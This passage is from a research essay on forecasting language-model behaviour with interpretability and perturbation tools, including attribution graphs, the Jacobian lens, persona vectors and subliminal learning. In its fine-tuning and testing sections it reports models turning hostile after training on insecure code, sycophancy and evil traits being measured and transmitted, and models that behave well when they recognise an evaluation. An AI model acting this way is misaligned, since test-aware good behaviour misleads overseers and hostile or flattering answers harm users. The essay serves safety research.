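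2. Put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks to make a substitute model.
3. Run the original model on one prompt and record its attention weights and the numbers that normalisation divides by. Hold all of these fixed in the substitute.
4. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, so that the substitute reproduces the original model exactly on this prompt.
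5. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on every later feature and on the output logits.

*Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, explains that freezing attention and normalisation makes the interactions between features linear. The result is an attribution graph, a network of features joined by weights that show how much each feature contributes to the next.

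Suppose feature A has a strength of 2 and adds 0.3 per unit to the input of feature B, and an error term adds 0.2, so B's input is 0.8. If a new prompt raises A to 3, the graph predicts an input of 1.1, assuming that attention and the error term stay the same. But the error term was recorded on the old prompt, and the graph has no rule for how it changes. So the substitute's exact match to the model on one prompt is no evidence that it will respond correctly to a change. The same is true of Golden's frozen matrices.

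Without the error terms to correct it, the largest transcoder gave the same top token as the original model on only 50% of prompts, according to another summary, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the judgement of the people who built the tool, and an explanation they find satisfying may still lead to poor predictions.

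Researchers test a graph by setting a feature to a new value in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, supports these tests on other models. They test the graph's predictive power because its predictions can turn out to be wrong, but each test covers only a few features on one prompt.

Freezing attention leaves out the routing term, which can make up most of the response. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them. But a graph for one prompt still has no variables for features that were inactive on that prompt, and a forecast about honesty has to cover prompts that nobody has written yet.

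*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists many of these difficulties, including large reconstruction errors and the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction. It presents better prediction of AI systems as one of the field's intended uses, which was a fair description of the field at the start of 2025.

### A first-order map averaged over many prompts

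The most relevant development of 2026 is itself a perturbation method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer at that token and every later one. They then averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

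Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation slightly along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

Averaging the derivatives over contexts removes effects that cancel out. Suppose a push along one direction raises the logit for "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, while a push along a second direction always raises it by 0.5. The first effect averages to zero and the second stays at 0.5. Averaging therefore makes the method less accurate on individual prompts, but it provides variables that have the same meaning in every context, which are necessary for a behavioural forecast.

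Gurnee and colleagues then used the directions to predict the effects of large changes. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When they swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

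These are semantic predictions, made before the intervention and right more often than not. They also concern large changes, for which nobody had reason to trust a linear estimate. This suggests that a direction can keep its meaning well beyond the range in which the size of its effect is proportional to the size of the intervention.

Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations with sums of at most about 25 of these directions and called the set of such sums the J-space. It explained no more than 10% of the variance in any layer. Yet in a separate test on 90 prompts, they split the average activation for an intermediate concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Exchanging only the inside part gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when they also kept the J-space from changing in response.

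The effect of an exchange also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and exchanged the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model answered French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. A derivative with respect to this variable would be large for the first two tasks and close to zero for the third, even though all three depend on knowing the language.

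Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which computations will use the J-space, but they have a partial warning sign. In a test of 192 exchanges, 76 succeeded, and in most of the failures the original concept had only a weak component along its direction. Doubling the size of the exchange raised the number of successes to 101.

Another of their experiments found sharp boundaries like those of activation plateaus, which derivatives at the starting point generally cannot locate. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

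### Replication and practical use

Most of these results concern Anthropic's own models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). His team reproduced several of the findings, including one about words in other languages. Swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on which item the model named. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be due to a weaker model or mistakes by his team.

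The test with intermediate steps gave an ambiguous result. Exchanging the direction for the final answer worked better than exchanging the direction for the intermediate concept, so the model may not have been using the intermediate concept at all. The directions for France and Paris, for example, are related, so exchanging the intermediate concept may have worked only because it partly changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, which is hard to explain if both exchanges change the same thing.

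Nanda suggests why a derivative should read out variables better than a fitted linear map. A map fitted to predict the final layer picks up everything that usually follows from a concept. An infinitesimal push does not trigger the further processing that produces those consequences, so its effect reflects the concept alone. A derivative describes only very small changes, which limits its use for forecasting but helps in finding out what the activation contains.

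He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour but less useful for confirming them. It can only identify concepts that have a single token. He expects it to miss some concepts and raise false alarms, and he expects these errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. Compute is less of a barrier. Ten prompts gave nearly as good a lens as 1,000, and his team built one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs.

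Of the three requirements, the lens makes a real advance in supplying variables. It helps less with defining a behaviour, since a direction for the token "honest" is not a measure of honesty. There is also little evidence that its directions keep their roles after further training, although Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space both before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

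### Three tests involving fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the hardest practical case, because a small set of examples can change behaviour on unrelated prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the answers did not mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, whereas the original model almost never did.

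The effect was smaller beyond the eight questions, with a rate of about 6% on a broader set that the researchers had chosen in advance. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a security class. The model trained on these examples gave almost no hostile answers. A forecast based only on the code would have missed this difference.

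Anyone could have made a first-order estimate by taking the dot product of the gradient from the flawed code and the gradient for a hostile answer to one of the questions. It is unknown whether the estimate would have been accurate, but the more basic obstacle was that nobody had a reason to compute it. Someone must choose a quantity before taking its derivative, and Betley and colleagues describe their result as surprising.

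*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much easier the problem becomes once someone has named the trait. The researchers studied evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination. For each trait, they prompted a model to show it and to avoid it, and used the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the trait's vector. They then fine-tuned two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, on a range of datasets, measured how far the activations had moved along each vector, and had another language model score the behaviour.

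Movement along a trait's vector during fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the trait's score afterwards. But measuring this movement requires the fine-tuned model, which one could simply test for the trait. A better forecast can be made before fine-tuning, by comparing how far the training answers lie along the vector with how far the original model's own answers to the same prompts do. This difference also predicted which datasets would strengthen a trait.

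The vectors were less specific to the traits they were named after than one might expect. Movement along one trait's vector correlated with the scores for other traits at 0.34 to 0.86, because bad datasets often made several traits worse together. As with the radius formula, a high correlation does not show that the predicted sizes are right. The scores may also depend on the judge, as they did in the LessWrong test of steering along such vectors.

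*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in this literature to predicting behaviour from perturbation theory. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

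A theorem in the paper explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀, and the teacher takes a small gradient step Δ_T that lowers some loss L, such as a penalty for not preferring owls. To first order, the teacher's outputs on any inputs then change by JΔ_T, where J is the Jacobian of those outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one step of size α to match those outputs under a squared-error loss, its weights change by

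Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T

The dot product of the two changes is α‖JΔ_T‖², which cannot be negative. Since Δ_T points down the gradient of L, a small enough step by the student cannot raise L to first order, and normally lowers it, even when the inputs have nothing to do with owls.

For example, suppose the model has two weights, p and q, with a number output of p + q and an owl score of p. Training the teacher on owls raises p by 0.1, so its number output rises by 0.1. A student that takes a step of size 0.5 to match the new number output raises both weights by 0.05. Its owl score therefore rises by 0.05, half as much as the teacher's, although its training data included nothing about owls. In a student with different starting weights, raising p might lower the owl score, and the same training would then reduce it.

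The theorem covers one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs. The actual students took many steps on sampled and filtered text, and the theorem does not predict that 12% will become 60%. It does predict the direction of a change in behaviour, without an account of how the model represents owls. In practice, it did not forecast the experiments, because an argument that applies to every trait does not show which traits are worth testing for.

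### Whether prediction has to wait for interpretability

Some researchers think that predicting a model's behaviour requires understanding the model better first. Emergent misalignment is good evidence for this view, because researchers lacked a reason to ask about hostility at all. Rough tools for suggesting such questions already exist. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model fabricated search results, the lens showed tokens such as "fake" and "injection", although the model's output did not necessarily mention either. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of that explanation himself.

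The reply is that researchers have made useful forecasts without a complete set of variables. The theorem on subliminal learning uses the model's gradients but doesn't require identifying its internal variables, and persona vectors need only a named trait and averaged activations. A complete set might also never be found, since autoencoders trained on the same data yield different variables.

Others would skip prediction and test the changed model directly. Running it gives exact results for the prompts one tries and avoids every approximation in this chain. A few minutes of asking general questions would also have been enough to catch emergent misalignment. If 6% of answers are hostile, 50 independent answers have a 95% chance of including at least one hostile answer.

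Testing works less well for rare behaviour, and for models that respond differently when they detect a test. Gurnee and colleagues found directions for "fake" and "fictional" active during safety evaluations, and removing them sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the ordinary test had not shown. Nanda cautions that removing those directions may only stop the model from writing certain words, which in turn changes what it does next. But if the model behaved well even partly because it recognised the test, a good score does not guarantee good behaviour in ordinary use. Direct testing also comes after the training run, which is too late for someone deciding whether to pay for it.

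Greenspan and colleagues hope that renormalisation can guarantee that no change confined to the discarded features will move a chosen behaviour by more than a stated error. This would be stronger than a forecast or a test. They argue that existing tools, which optimise for accurate copies or readable labels, cannot offer such a guarantee because they do not bound the effect of what they leave out. This is a good argument, and the error terms in circuit tracing illustrate it.

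The difficulty is deciding what to discard. One approach that Greenspan and colleagues discuss keeps the largest patterns in the activations and drops the low-variance remainder. The J-space results suggest that variance alone is an unreliable guide, because a part of the activation with less than a tenth of the variance accounted for most of the effect in the reasoning tests. Greenspan and colleagues anticipate this problem, listing "dangerously irrelevant" features, which fade from the coarse description but still affect large-scale behaviour, among the ways their programme could fail. They also expect rigorous bounds to hold at first only in toy models and under restricted conditions.

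For real models, they suggest checking the claim by perturbing the discarded directions and measuring the behaviour. Such a check can refute a bound, but passing it is only weak evidence that the bound holds. Suppose 1,000 discarded directions can each move a score by 0.001. Perturbing them all with random signs typically moves the score by about 0.03, while perturbing them all with the harmful signs moves it by 1. Random trials would almost never produce that combination, and searching for it would require knowing which way each direction moves the score.
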